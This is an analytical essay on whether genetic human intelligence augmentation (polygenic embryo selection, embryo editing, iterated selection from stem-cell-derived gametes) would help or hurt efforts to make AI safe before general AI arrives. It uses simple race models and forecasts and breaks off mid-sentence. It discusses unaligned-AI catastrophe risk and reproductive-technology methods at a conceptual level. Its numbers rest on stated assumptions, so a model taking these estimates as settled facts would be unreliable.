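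Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called such promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review of the debate, reports that fertility clinics don't offer polygenic screening as standard care. Nobody has yet been able to follow a large group of selected children to adulthood to see whether the predictions come true.

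Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, though loopholes remain, according to an opinion article in Live Science (2026). Such bans may mostly send determined parents to countries that allow it. They would still reduce the number of parents who use the method, which matters a great deal because it adds only a few IQ points per child.

Governments are stricter about editing embryos. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create such babies. Companies are still preparing to edit embryos. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, wants to prove that the benefits of its technology for repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup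 wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

Raising intelligence by editing genes would take hundreds of changes, far more than repairing one faulty gene. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage elsewhere in the genome, an embryo with 200 edits would have only a 13% chance of avoiding such damage. Editing also requires knowing exactly which letter of DNA has the effect, whereas selection can rely on a marker that is usually inherited with the relevant variant.

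### Eggs from stem cells and repeated selection

Stronger methods would work on cells in a dish before anyone made the embryo that would become a child. A laboratory could edit stem cells, grow each into a colony, read the DNA of a few cells from each colony and discard colonies with damaged DNA. It could instead turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. Researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs grown this way, but no one has produced a human baby this way.

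With human eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, a laboratory could repeat embryo selection many times. It would choose the best embryos, grow new eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and choose again. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, credits Carl Shulman with first describing this method in its current form in 2009. The method would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. At 7.4 points a round, five rounds would add 37 points, although later rounds would probably add less as the remaining genetic differences ran out.

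Chromosome selection would take a different approach. People have two copies of each chromosome and pass on a random mixture of them. Suppose a laboratory could instead pick the better copy of each of the 22 ordinary chromosomes from both parents. If the chromosomes mattered equally, the child's polygenic score would rise by about

$$2 \times 22 \times 0.56 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{44}} \approx 3.7$$

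standard deviations. The square root is the spread of a single chromosome's contribution, and 0.56 is the advantage of the better of two. Among ordinary embryos, the best of ten gains only about 1.1 standard deviations in its score.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that repeated selection during the formation of eggs and sperm could raise the polygenic score for intelligence by more than ten standard deviations. He estimates, very roughly, that each genome would cost $100,000 and take a few months. Existing scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ, so he takes each standard deviation of score to be worth at least a third of a standard deviation in intelligence. An increase of ten standard deviations in the score would then add about 50 IQ points. But the 12% comes from comparing people in different families, and the genes themselves may explain much less.

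| Increase in polygenic score | If $r$ is 0.15 | If $r$ is 0.33 | If $r$ is 0.456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 standard deviations | 8 points | 19 points | 26 points |
| 10 standard deviations | 23 points | 50 points | 68 points |

So the size of the gain depends heavily on whose accuracy figure is right. The table also assumes the relationship stays linear far beyond the scores of anyone alive. Lin and colleagues found no sign of a curve among existing people, but nobody has a score ten standard deviations above average.

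Side effects are another worry. The commercial score showed no harmful link with autism and was associated with slightly fewer symptoms of several mental disorders, which is reassuring about small changes. But the critic describes an analysis of British data in which variants that seemed to raise IQ in people who inherited them tended to be associated with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. The most likely explanation is a hidden bias in the studies, but a bias that hardly matters when choosing among five embryos could matter a lot over ten rounds of selection.

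Benson-Tilsen thinks the main technical obstacle is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm have a particular pattern of these marks, which an embryo needs to develop normally. Biologists don't fully understand this pattern or how to recreate it in lab-grown cells. A mistake could injure the resulting child, who could not have consented to the experiment.

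### The wait for the children

A child conceived in early 2030 could finish a first degree and start research in about 2052. Someone unusually gifted might contribute a few years sooner. A child born from an embryo chosen today could be doing research by about 2049, but would have gained only a few IQ points from the selection.

Strong methods would take longer because nobody can use them yet. In a comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen guessed that with $200 million to $1 billion, the methods might be technically ready in five to ten years. Children conceived between 2031 and 2036 could start doing research between about 2053 and 2058. He expects few parents to use the methods at first, and regulators to hinder their use.

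Another commenter, who expected general AI in five to 20 years, estimated that augmentation would take about 50 years but called the number a wild guess. The commenter reasoned that strong augmentation would need two generations, because regulators would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before they allowed larger changes. That reasoning is sensible, since drug companies usually can't skip safety trials just because a treatment looks promising. Here the trial would last about 20 years.

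Most of the forecasts from people who run AI companies put general AI before 2035. If they are right, the first strongly augmented children will be in nursery school or not yet born when it arrives. The expert panel's median forecast of 2050 allows more time, but is still slightly earlier than 2052.

### Whether it is already too late

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic methods will be almost useless if general AI comes within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. He argues that current AI systems have learned mostly from human work, so their rapid progress may reflect how much they have copied rather than how well they can think for themselves. Copying doesn't seem to explain some of what they do now, such as the research tasks on which METR found rapid improvement. Still, even a modest argument for longer forecasts leaves some chance that general AI won't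 arrive until the 2050s.

His more interesting reply is that a small chance may be enough. Suppose that general AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a chance $h$ of arriving in any given year, and that augmented researchers would end the danger if they came first. Bringing them forward by a year helps only if AI would have arrived in exactly that year. If they would otherwise arrive $T + 1$ years from now, the chance of this is

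$$h(1-h)^{T}$$

For augmented researchers who arrive in 2052 instead of 2053, $T$ is about 26.

| Yearly chance of general AI, $h$ | Median wait for general AI | Chance of none before 2052 | Risk removed by arriving a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 26% | 1.3 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 6% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.3% | 0.06 |

In the first row, a year is worth a great deal, since few projects could plausibly cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a whole percentage point. In the last row, it is worth about a twentieth as much. Most forecasts from AI companies fall between the second and third rows. If augmented researchers would reduce the danger without eliminating it, all these figures are too high, and each has to be multiplied by the share of the risk the researchers would remove.

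Benson-Tilsen adds that hardly anyone works on augmentation, so one more person there might achieve more than the 3,000th person working on AI safety. That is a fair point about where to send the next few million dollars, but augmented children would still take just as long to grow up.

Other commenters doubted that intelligence is what humanity lacks. One calculated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them are working on the risks of AI. That figure assumes a world average of 100 and may be far too high. An average of 90 would give about a million, but even a million people could have made AI safety a much larger field than it is. Another commenter feared that parents and companies would select for IQ and neglect wisdom, because only IQ has a test.

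## Whether augmentation shortens or lengthens the time for safety work

If augmented people grow up before general AI exists, some will work on making it safe and others on building it. General AI would then probably arrive sooner, leaving fewer years for safety work. Smarter researchers also get more done in a year, however, so they could finish more safety work in that shorter time.

### Years and work

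In the race model, general AI takes $C = 20$ units of work at a rate $c$ per year, alignment takes $A = 30$ at a rate $a$, and society can delay deployment for $D$ years. The alignment work that researchers finish before anyone deploys general AI is

$$W = a\left(\frac{C}{c} + D\right)$$

and alignment is ready in time if $W$ is at least 30. Both rates are 1 at present, so $W$ also measures the effective time, meaning how many years of work at today's pace researchers can fit in.

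Suppose there is no delay and augmentation doubles both rates. General AI arrives in year 10 instead of year 20. By then alignment researchers, working at two units a year, have done the same 20 units they would have done in 20 years without augmentation, so effective time hasn't changed even though calendar time has halved. Alignment is ready in year 15, which is still too late. *The basic argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about economic growth, which brings both dangerous technologies and their solutions closer.

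A delay changes the result because augmented researchers get more done during it. If society can hold AI back for eight years, ordinary researchers have until year 28 but don't finish until year 30. With both rates doubled, augmented researchers have until year 18 and finish in year 15. The delay gives them time for 16 more units of work, compared with eight for ordinary researchers.

This works only if the delay stays eight years long. A law against deployment might keep it at eight years. But in Gan's model, the delay is the time a rival needs to catch up with a leader that stops, and augmented rivals would catch up faster. If they took four years instead of eight, the deadline would be year 14, and alignment would come a year too late.

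Some protections also take just as long however clever people are. Suppose safety depends on a treaty that takes 12 years to negotiate and put into force. Without augmentation, general AI would arrive in year 20, eight years after the treaty was ready. If augmentation brought general AI forward to year 10, the treaty would come two years too late.

| What safety depends on | Ordinary researchers | Both rates doubled |
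|---|---|---|
| Alignment, with no delay | Ready in year 30, needed by 20: fails | Ready in year 15, needed by 10: fails |
| Alignment, with a fixed eight-year delay | Ready in year 30, needed by 28: fails | Ready in year 15, needed by 18: works |
| Alignment, with an eight-year lead that halves | Ready in year 30, needed by 28: fails | Ready in year 15, needed by 14: fails |
| A treaty that takes 12 years | Ready in year 12, needed by 20: works | Ready in year 12, needed by 10: fails |

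The last row applies only if negotiators start at once. Betz's (2017) reconstruction of the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes the premise that society will prepare seriously only once a large effort to build such an AI is under way. If negotiators waited until researchers had done a quarter of the AI work, they would start in year 5 and finish in year 17, still in time. With both rates doubled, they would start halfway through year 3 and finish four and a half years late.

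The table also assumes that augmentation takes effect immediately. If both rates double in year $s$ instead, general AI arrives in year $10 + s/2$ and alignment in year $15 + s/2$. The shortfall is five years for any $s$ below 20, so late augmentation reduces it as much as early augmentation does. If augmentation starts in year 16, general AI arrives in year 18, six years after the treaty comes into force, and an eight-year delay still leaves enough time to finish alignment.

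Augmented researchers who start after year 20 have no direct effect unless someone is holding AI back. They may well start too late, since strongly augmented people probably can't begin research before the 2050s and most forecasts from AI companies put general AI before 2035.

### Muehlhauser's case for going slowly

Luke Muehlhauser considered the likely effects of augmentation in 2013 and leaned against it, mainly because of how it would affect economic growth.

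Muehlhauser considered whether augmentation might be necessary because only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build an aligned AI. He doubted this, and thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against unaligned AI. One reader, who believed a properly funded project could build general AI in about a decade, replied that if this estimate was right, Muehlhauser's institute was on the wrong track.

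Augmentation would help most if only safety researchers had it. In the model, raising the rate of alignment work to 1.5 while AI work stays at 1 closes the gap completely. Muehlhauser thought it would be very hard to keep a technique secret. Its use might still be limited to safety researchers if it had a side effect such as a 10% chance of cancer, since people devoted to making AI safe might accept that risk when most AI researchers would not. Another reader suggested that safety organisations could pay for their employees to have genetically enhanced children. The reader who expected AI in a decade objected that secrets leak, and that keeping them distracts a project and drives people away. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone can use augmentation, because restricting it seems to him impractical and ethically dubious.

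Muehlhauser accepted a point he credited to Carl Shulman, that smarter designers would rely more on understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. That shift should favour alignment if computing power helps AI development more than it helps alignment. He expected the effect to be too small to matter.

Muehlhauser gave the most weight to augmentation's effect on growth. A powerful form of augmentation would probably spread widely and speed up the economy and all of science. He leaned towards Yudkowsky's view that this would help unaligned AI more than aligned AI, since alignment seemed to need more work that must be done in sequence. He disliked this conclusion, and recalled reading some economic news with glee before remembering that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

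Economic growth may be only loosely connected to AI progress, though. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* pointed out that research is a tiny part of the world economy, so almost anything could affect research more than growth does. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) notes that if slow growth caused wars, and wars caused an AI arms race, slower growth would speed up AI.

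The Center's essay also gives a better reason to prefer slow growth than the one Muehlhauser relied on. If AI arrives when the economy reaches a certain size, what matters is how much society learns before then. If people in the Middle Ages had rushed to the verge of general AI, their institutions would have improved quickly too, but probably not as much as they did over the following centuries. Some learning, like the 12-year treaty, may take time no matter how fast the economy grows.

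In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, another participant imagined a generation of genetically engineered geniuses who would take over AI research when they grew up. Faster economic growth would make AI more likely to arrive before then, because it would speed up AI development but would not make children mature faster.

Economic growth looks less important now than it did in 2013. A few companies pay for most of the work on leading AI systems, and they have raised their spending far faster than the economy has grown. What a few thousand very able people choose to work on may matter more than whether the economy grows by 2% or 3%.

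Anyone who prefers slower growth also has to say whether less intelligent politicians would make the world safer, a question raised in the same discussion. Benson-Tilsen turns this into an argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where he explains why he expects augmentation to reduce the danger. He reasons that making people less intelligent wouldn't make AI safer, and that the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would help. He admits that this isn't really a proof. In the second part of the essay, he raises the objection that institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could disrupt them even if everyone would eventually be better off.

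### Ideas and computing power

Augmentation would speed up some kinds of AI research more than others. Benson-Tilsen lists ways it could do harm, not all of which he believes, and distinguishes speculative "Blue" research from "Red" research, which tries partly working ideas on an enormous scale. A Blue researcher looking for a new kind of learning algorithm may need only an ordinary computer, while a Red project needs data centres, power stations and a great deal of money. In his rough model, Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but Blue research does more to bring general AI closer in the long run.

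Blue research would gain most directly from augmentation, because it is limited by a shortage of difficult ideas. It is also the hardest kind to regulate, because a few mathematicians can do it without the large data centres that inspectors can find by their electricity use.

Red research would gain less directly, since smarter people can't do much to speed up physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. But it offers money and prestige, and it kept attracting people through years of public warnings about AI. One argument on Benson-Tilsen's list is that augmented children who grew up hearing about both the dangers and the salaries might still choose red research for the pay. Researchers could check part of this now by counting how many past winners of mathematics competitions went on to build AI and how many went into AI safety.

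But he argues in the first part of his essay that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. People who only want a powerful AI can also learn by trial and error, while people who want a safe one may have to work out in advance what would go wrong. If so, extra intelligence should help alignment more than it helps people build powerful AI.

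The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Alignment may need difficult ideas more than Red research does, but Blue research may need them just as much. So the effect of augmentation depends on whether Red or Blue research leads to general AI.

Another argument on the list, about the supply of talent, leads to the same conclusion. The argument is that alignment would benefit mainly from more extremely intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from more people who are merely very bright. If 100,000 of the children born in one year gained 50 IQ points, as in the earlier example, the number born that year with IQs above 130 would rise by about 3%, but the number above 160 would be about seven times as large. Strong augmentation would therefore favour work that depends on the rarest talent. This would be good for safety if AI companies mostly needed more competent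 engineers, but much less good if their progress depended on finding someone like Einstein.

### How much of a treaty is thinking

Benson-Tilsen also lists the argument that augmentation would help regulation less than it would help research. Campaigners have to explain the danger to many people, who need time to absorb it, and politicians have other concerns and have to negotiate with one another. None of these tasks depends on a brilliant idea. And if augmentation works only on embryos, almost everyone in government would be unaugmented for decades after the first augmented researchers started work.

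If that is right, regulators who fall even slightly behind may lose control altogether. Benson-Tilsen compares this to tax evasion and pirated media. Augmentation could also distract regulators if countries that might have negotiated over AI quarrelled over enhanced children instead.

Events in 2026 support part of this. In a September letter, New York legislators asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a way to pace their work, because the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. They asked for a framework that outsiders can verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

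But verification is partly a research problem. In July, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which says the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI deliberately, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Somebody has to invent those tools, and *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts treaties and professional rules among the difficult problems that smarter people would have a better chance of solving.

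How much this helps depends on how the 12 years are split between inventing ways to detect cheating and diplomacy. If each took six years, doubling the speed of invention would cut the total to nine years. The treaty would then come into force a year before general AI arrived in year 10, instead of two years after it. If invention took only two years, the treaty would take 11 years and still be late. Historians could test which split is more realistic by looking at what took up the time in past arms-control negotiations.

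Benson-Tilsen also makes a political argument for augmentation. A technology may help a few people escape the rules if only they can use it, but making it available to everybody also strengthens the majority who enforce those rules. This assumes that most people want to restrain AI and parents with ordinary incomes can afford the technology fairly soon.

### Whether people would still want general AI

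Augmentation could slow AI development by weakening the reasons for building AI. The usual case for general AI is that it would cure diseases, make energy cheap and produce discoveries people can't make. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already doing these things, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI. In 2013, one of Muehlhauser's readers similarly suggested that augmentation might advance so quickly that research on superhuman AI would never be worth the money.

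A commenter under Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) found this implausible. The commenter argued that people build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than a genius and to need less sleep, not because they fear a shortage of geniuses. Benson-Tilsen replied that the shortage matters when somebody proposes a worldwide ban, because supporters of AI then ask who will cure cancer without it, and he would like to have an answer. He isn't sure why people pursue general AI and wants someone to investigate what would make researchers stop working on it. Careful interviews could settle some of this without waiting for augmented people.

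The promise of abundance from human augmentation might weaken public support for AI without much changing AI companies' plans. A firm that could sell an AI chemist for a tenth of a human chemist's salary would still want to build one, even if there were already many excellent human chemists.

Benson-Tilsen also expects very clever people to change AI researchers' opinions. He says a researcher can now dismiss outsiders' warnings by thinking that they don't understand the technology. That would be harder if many people were obviously smarter than the researcher and knew more about AI, and nearly all of them said nobody should build it, though his argument assumes they would agree with him.

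The July statement is the closest thing to a test so far, because its signers are industry insiders. It had 1,224 signatures. The head of an AI watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that such agreement across rival companies was striking. The statement asked for tools to slow AI in future, not for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading figures in the industry increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

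Six weeks later, OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which people hailed as a "generational leap" towards AGI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes someone who thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So respected insiders have changed what the industry talks about, but competition still seems to influence what it builds more than they do. A larger and smarter group might do better, especially at persuading governments to restrain every company at once.

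More speculatively, he also suspects that some gifted children turn to AI because school and other children have made them miserable, and that fewer would if they grew up among equals. He estimates that the share of such people could be 4% or 40%, which is too wide a range to support any conclusion.

### Rivals who see it coming

People can react to augmentation long before it works. Benson-Tilsen lists the possibility that AI companies would hurry because they expected augmented people to replace them or stop their research. A government might also rush to build general AI if a rival country was raising a generation of geniuses and wouldn't share the technology.

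This could do harm even if the geniuses arrived too late to help. Suppose they were due in year 25 of the model, and fear of them made AI researchers work 10% faster from the start. General AI would arrive in about year 18 instead of year 20, while alignment would still take 30 years. The gap between the two would grow from 10 years to almost 12.

Nobody could count on keeping augmentation research secret. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* openly describes the sort of research one grant recommender wants to speed up. So far, though, fear of rivals gives AI companies a much more obvious reason to hurry than fear of augmented children who won't start work for decades. The pressure to hurry would probably be strongest if a method worked on adults within a year or two, particularly if a government developed it in secret. That is another drawback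 of the secret programme Muehlhauser considered.

Anticipating human augmentation could also slow AI development. People who expect capable help in 2055 have a reason to wait for it, and governments can more easily justify a delay that has a purpose and an end. Nobody has measured either effect. Researchers could survey company leaders and officials about how they would respond to a rival's programme, but the answers would be weak evidence of what they would do.

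### The break-even delay

The model shows how these disagreements bear on the answer. With both rates at 1 today, augmentation lengthens the effective time if

$$a\left(\frac{C}{c} + D\right) > C + D$$

If it speeds up alignment at least as much as AI development, any fixed delay is enough to satisfy this. If it speeds up AI development more, the delay has to be long enough to make up for the lost years:

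$$D > \frac{C\,(1 - a/c)}{a - 1}$$

The table assumes that augmentation doubles the rate of AI work from the start, and varies how much it helps alignment.

| Rate of alignment work, $a$ | Delay above which augmentation adds effective time | Delay needed to finish alignment in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 years | 5 years |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 40 | 15 |

Without augmentation, alignment needs a delay of 10 years. If augmentation made alignment work 1.8 times as fast, the necessary delay would fall by a third, to about 6.7 years, even though AI research would have sped up more. If it made alignment work only 1.2 times as fast, the necessary delay would increase by half, to 15 years.

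Augmentation therefore lengthens the effective time for safety work when alignment gains nearly as much as AI research and some authority can hold AI back for a fixed number of years. It shortens that time when AI research gains much more. If both gain equally but the only delay comes from a lead over rivals, who close it proportionately faster when they are smarter, the effective time stays the same. Augmentation makes people less safe if they rely on institutions that need a fixed number of years to prepare, however smart people are, unless it arrives after those institutions are ready.

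These conditions are linked to when general AI arrives. If scaling up today's methods is enough, general AI will probably exist before strongly augmented people grow up. Those people could still make a difference in two kinds of future. In the first, scaling falls short and general AI requires new ideas. Augmented people would then arrive in time to help with alignment, but they would also be the people most able to supply those ideas. In the second, governments have already held AI back for decades. Augmentation looks considerably safer in that future, because each further year of delay would produce more alignment work than it does now.

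## Whether smarter people would build safer AI

A research team that works twice as fast can also cause a disaster in half the time. So increasing human intelligence would make AI safer only if smarter people made fewer serious mistakes or were better at noticing when they were about to make one.

### Two minimum levels of intelligence

In 2011, Wei Dai argued for making people smarter before trying to build superintelligence. Dai thought humans were at best barely intelligent enough to build an unaligned superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if building an aligned one required the same minimum intelligence.

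The words "just barely" matter because the chance that the best human teams can build aligned AI depends on how far they are above the minimum for unaligned AI. Suppose the minimum IQ needed to build aligned AI is between 0 and 60 points higher than the minimum for unaligned AI, with every value equally likely. If the best teams are five points above the minimum for unaligned AI, the chance that they can also build aligned AI is 5/60, or about 8%. If they are 30 points above it, the chance is 50%.

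A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the margin is small because Homo sapiens is only about a quarter of a million years old, so people are probably not far above the minimum intelligence needed for technology. But building AI may take more or less intelligence than that minimum. Companies have made rapid progress since 2011 by enlarging networks that nobody fully understands, which suggests that unaligned AI is easier to build than Dai assumed. This gives little reason to think that aligned AI is easier to build too if the minimum intelligence it requires is unrelated to the minimum for unaligned AI.

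Luke Muehlhauser thought ordinary talent would be enough within 50 to 150 years. He expected any failure to come from a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. He knew too many very intelligent people who would welcome an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given thing. Random noise scores extremely high on this measure, so such an AI might fill the world with static. If Muehlhauser is right, raising IQ may not bring people much closer to aligned AI.

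### A risk that rises and then falls

Dai also thought that the risk of accidentally building unaligned AI would first rise and then fall as the builders became more intelligent. People of low ability can't build a powerful AI. More able people can build one before they know how to make it safe. Even more able people either build a safe one or realise that they can't and stop.

*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) describes what may be a real case in which a slightly cleverer team would have been more dangerous. Around 2013, Yudkowsky's institute planned to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. Dai thinks it was lucky that the institute's ideas "fell wide of the mark", because if they had nearly worked, the institute might well have destroyed the world.

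A simple model shows where a gain of 15 or 50 points might lead. Let $x$ be a team's ability in IQ points. The team has an even chance of being able to build general AI at $x = u$, and an even chance of being able to build aligned AI at $x = v$. The chance that it builds an unaligned AI is then

$$R(x) = F\!\left(\frac{x-u}{10}\right) - F\!\left(\frac{x-v}{10}\right), \qquad F(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

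The table uses invented numbers, with $u = 150$ and a team that starts at 160.

| Ability needed for aligned AI, $v$ | Risk now | After a gain of 15 points | After a gain of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 46% | 30% | 2% |
| 190 | 68% | 74% | 12% |
| 230 | 73% | 92% | 88% |

If aligned AI is only a little harder to build, both gains help. If it is considerably harder, the small gain makes matters slightly worse and the large one makes them much better. In the last row, even a 50-point gain leaves the team more dangerous than before.

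The risk rises only because the team might otherwise fail to build anything. If people already know how to build general AI and governments are holding it back, that protection is gone, so the first term in the formula becomes 1 and every extra point reduces the risk. For $v = 190$, the risk falls from 95% to 82% with the small gain and to 12% with the large one. Augmentation is therefore more dangerous when general AI still needs new ideas, because failing to find them is part of what keeps people safe.

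Much also depends on whether smarter builders would know when they had failed. One of Muehlhauser's readers suggested comparing how often a team correctly believes it has an aligned AI with how often it mistakenly believes so. Suppose that 10 of an ordinary team's 100 designs are safe, and that it approves all of these and a fifth of the unsafe ones. It approves 10 safe designs and 18 unsafe ones. If a smarter team produces 30 safe designs out of 100 and checks its designs equally well, it approves 30 safe designs and 14 unsafe ones. But if its members are also better at convincing themselves that a design is safe, and approve two fifths of the unsafe ones, they approve 28 unsafe designs, 10 more than the ordinary team.

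### Whether IQ brings better judgement

Some errors of judgement are nearly as common among clever people as among everyone else. In experiments that the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 2008, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to say that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. Students with higher scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, were about as biased as the others.

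Other kinds of rationality are much more closely related to intelligence. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, and scores on it correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability. Much of that test concerns probability, numbers and scientific reasoning, in which people with high IQs have an obvious advantage. At a correlation of 0.7, a gain of 50 IQ points would predict an improvement in rational thinking of about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with only two thirds of a standard deviation at a correlation of 0.2. Both predictions hold only if intelligence causes the improvement and the pattern continues among people far more intelligent than those in the studies.

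Forecasting tournaments test judgement against real events. In the research that named the best forecasters "superforecasters", they scored higher on intelligence tests than about 80% of the public, while the ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70%. So good forecasters are usually bright, but they don't have to be geniuses. Keeping an open mind and revising forecasts often also helped, and some of the skill can be taught, since about an hour of training made people roughly 10% more accurate. But the skill doesn't carry over to every subject. Superforecasters were among the people who most underestimated recent progress in AI.

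Studies of exceptionally able people mostly measure achievement. One American project followed 320 people who had scored among the top one in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By about age 38, 44% had doctorates, which is good evidence that ability still matters for achievement at the very top of the ability range. But a doctorate doesn't show that someone picks important problems or would abandon a dangerous one.

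There is better evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate. The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) had groups play a repeated game in which each player could gain by betraying a partner, but both did better if they kept cooperating. Groups with high and low intelligence scores cooperated about equally at first. The high-scoring groups then learned to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation in the others declined. AI companies face a similar temptation, but they may not get many chances to learn to cooperate during their race.

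If alignment depends heavily on skills that IQ doesn't measure, augmentation would speed it up less than it speeds up other AI research. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that alignment needs unusual patience, humility, and a habit of looking for ways a design could fail. Suppose raw problem-solving takes up 30% of the time in alignment research and 60% in AI development, and augmented people do that part ten times as fast. Alignment then goes

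$$\frac{1}{0.7 + 0.3/10} \approx 1.4$$

times as fast, while AI development goes about 2.2 times as fast.

By 2026 Dai had become more doubtful about augmentation, because hardly any of the millions of people with IQs above 145 work on AI risk. In a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he wrote that ten years earlier they might not have thought about AI, but that this no longer explains their absence. He concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, augmentation might do little to improve humanity's poor strategy while creating harder strategic problems.

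Benson-Tilsen replied that this was probably now his most important uncertainty. He still expected to conclude that augmentation is very valuable, but he thought the point also made it more important to develop other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to raise augmented children in a healthy intellectual culture.

Dai's observation is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety, and that 100 of them are among the five million people in the world with IQs above 145. Then one in 50,000 people with such IQs works on AI safety, compared with about one in 2.7 million people overall. "Hardly any" would still be more than 50 times the overall rate. Some of that difference would exist because research jobs require ability, but jobs building AI also require it and have attracted far more of these people.

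A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* wrote that existing geniuses have done more to advance unaligned AI than aligned AI. To the commenter, intelligence and good decisions about AI risk seemed largely unrelated. This didn't fit the idea that augmentation would get people past a dangerous middle range, in which they are clever enough to advance AI but not clever enough to see why they shouldn't. And millions of people are already cleverer than the politicians and executives who make the decisions, but that hasn't put them in charge.

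In an earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen explained why much smarter builders might still stop. People find a danger harder to ignore when they understand it vividly than when it seems abstract and distant. Someone who has played with exponential growth since childhood, for example, can be frightened at once by the first thousand cases of a new disease. A smarter AI researcher might likewise find it harder to avoid seeing what could go wrong. Benson-Tilsen admits that very intelligent people can also deceive themselves. His argument is most plausible for large gains in intelligence, but that makes it hard to test, because people that intelligent don't exist yet.

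### The reversal test

People may also oppose augmentation simply because they are used to the present level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe how strong this bias can be. When researchers offered Californian electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of those with a reliable supply preferred the combination they already had, as did 58% of those with a much less reliable supply.

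Bostrom and Ord propose a check for bias. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think it wouldn't, they have to explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. That is rarely true, so without an explanation we should suspect bias. Benson-Tilsen applies this check to AI, arguing that smarter people would probably make AI safer because less intelligent people wouldn't.

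But Dai's curve gives a reason to think that less intelligence might help. In the middle row of the table above, a loss of 15 points would cut the risk from 68% to 37%, because the team would probably fail to build anything. A gain of 50 points would cut it to 12%. Present ability would be close to the worst level, and a large enough change in either direction would reduce the risk. This doesn't imply that lower intelligence would be good overall, since it would also mean fewer cures and poorer government.

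One explanation that could pass the test is Benson-Tilsen's point that augmentation could disrupt institutions adapted to people as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden of a transition can justify leaving things alone, and give the example of American reluctance to adopt the metric system. They reply that society would bear this burden only once, whereas the benefits of greater intelligence would be permanent. For AI, that reply works only if the institutions recover in time. If augmentation weakened regulators for 20 years and someone built unaligned AI in year 15, society would never get the lasting benefits.

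Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version of the test. In it, a chemical in the water is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to cancel it out. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone smarter than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to add more of the chemical to prevent this. They argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in that case, it should also be good to raise it without the poisoning.

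The example is persuasive about augmentation in general but less so about AI, because most reasons not to poison the water have nothing to do with who builds AI. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best one. A gain of 30 to 50 points is such a change. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overestimate how often the test is useful and overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to answer it.

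### Intelligence without better motives

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people smarter without making them morally better would increase the risk of catastrophe. Smarter people would speed up science, and scientific progress gives more people access to destructive weapons. Even if almost everyone is decent, a large population will contain a few people who want to use them.

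The size of the group matters more than it might seem. If each of $n$ people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

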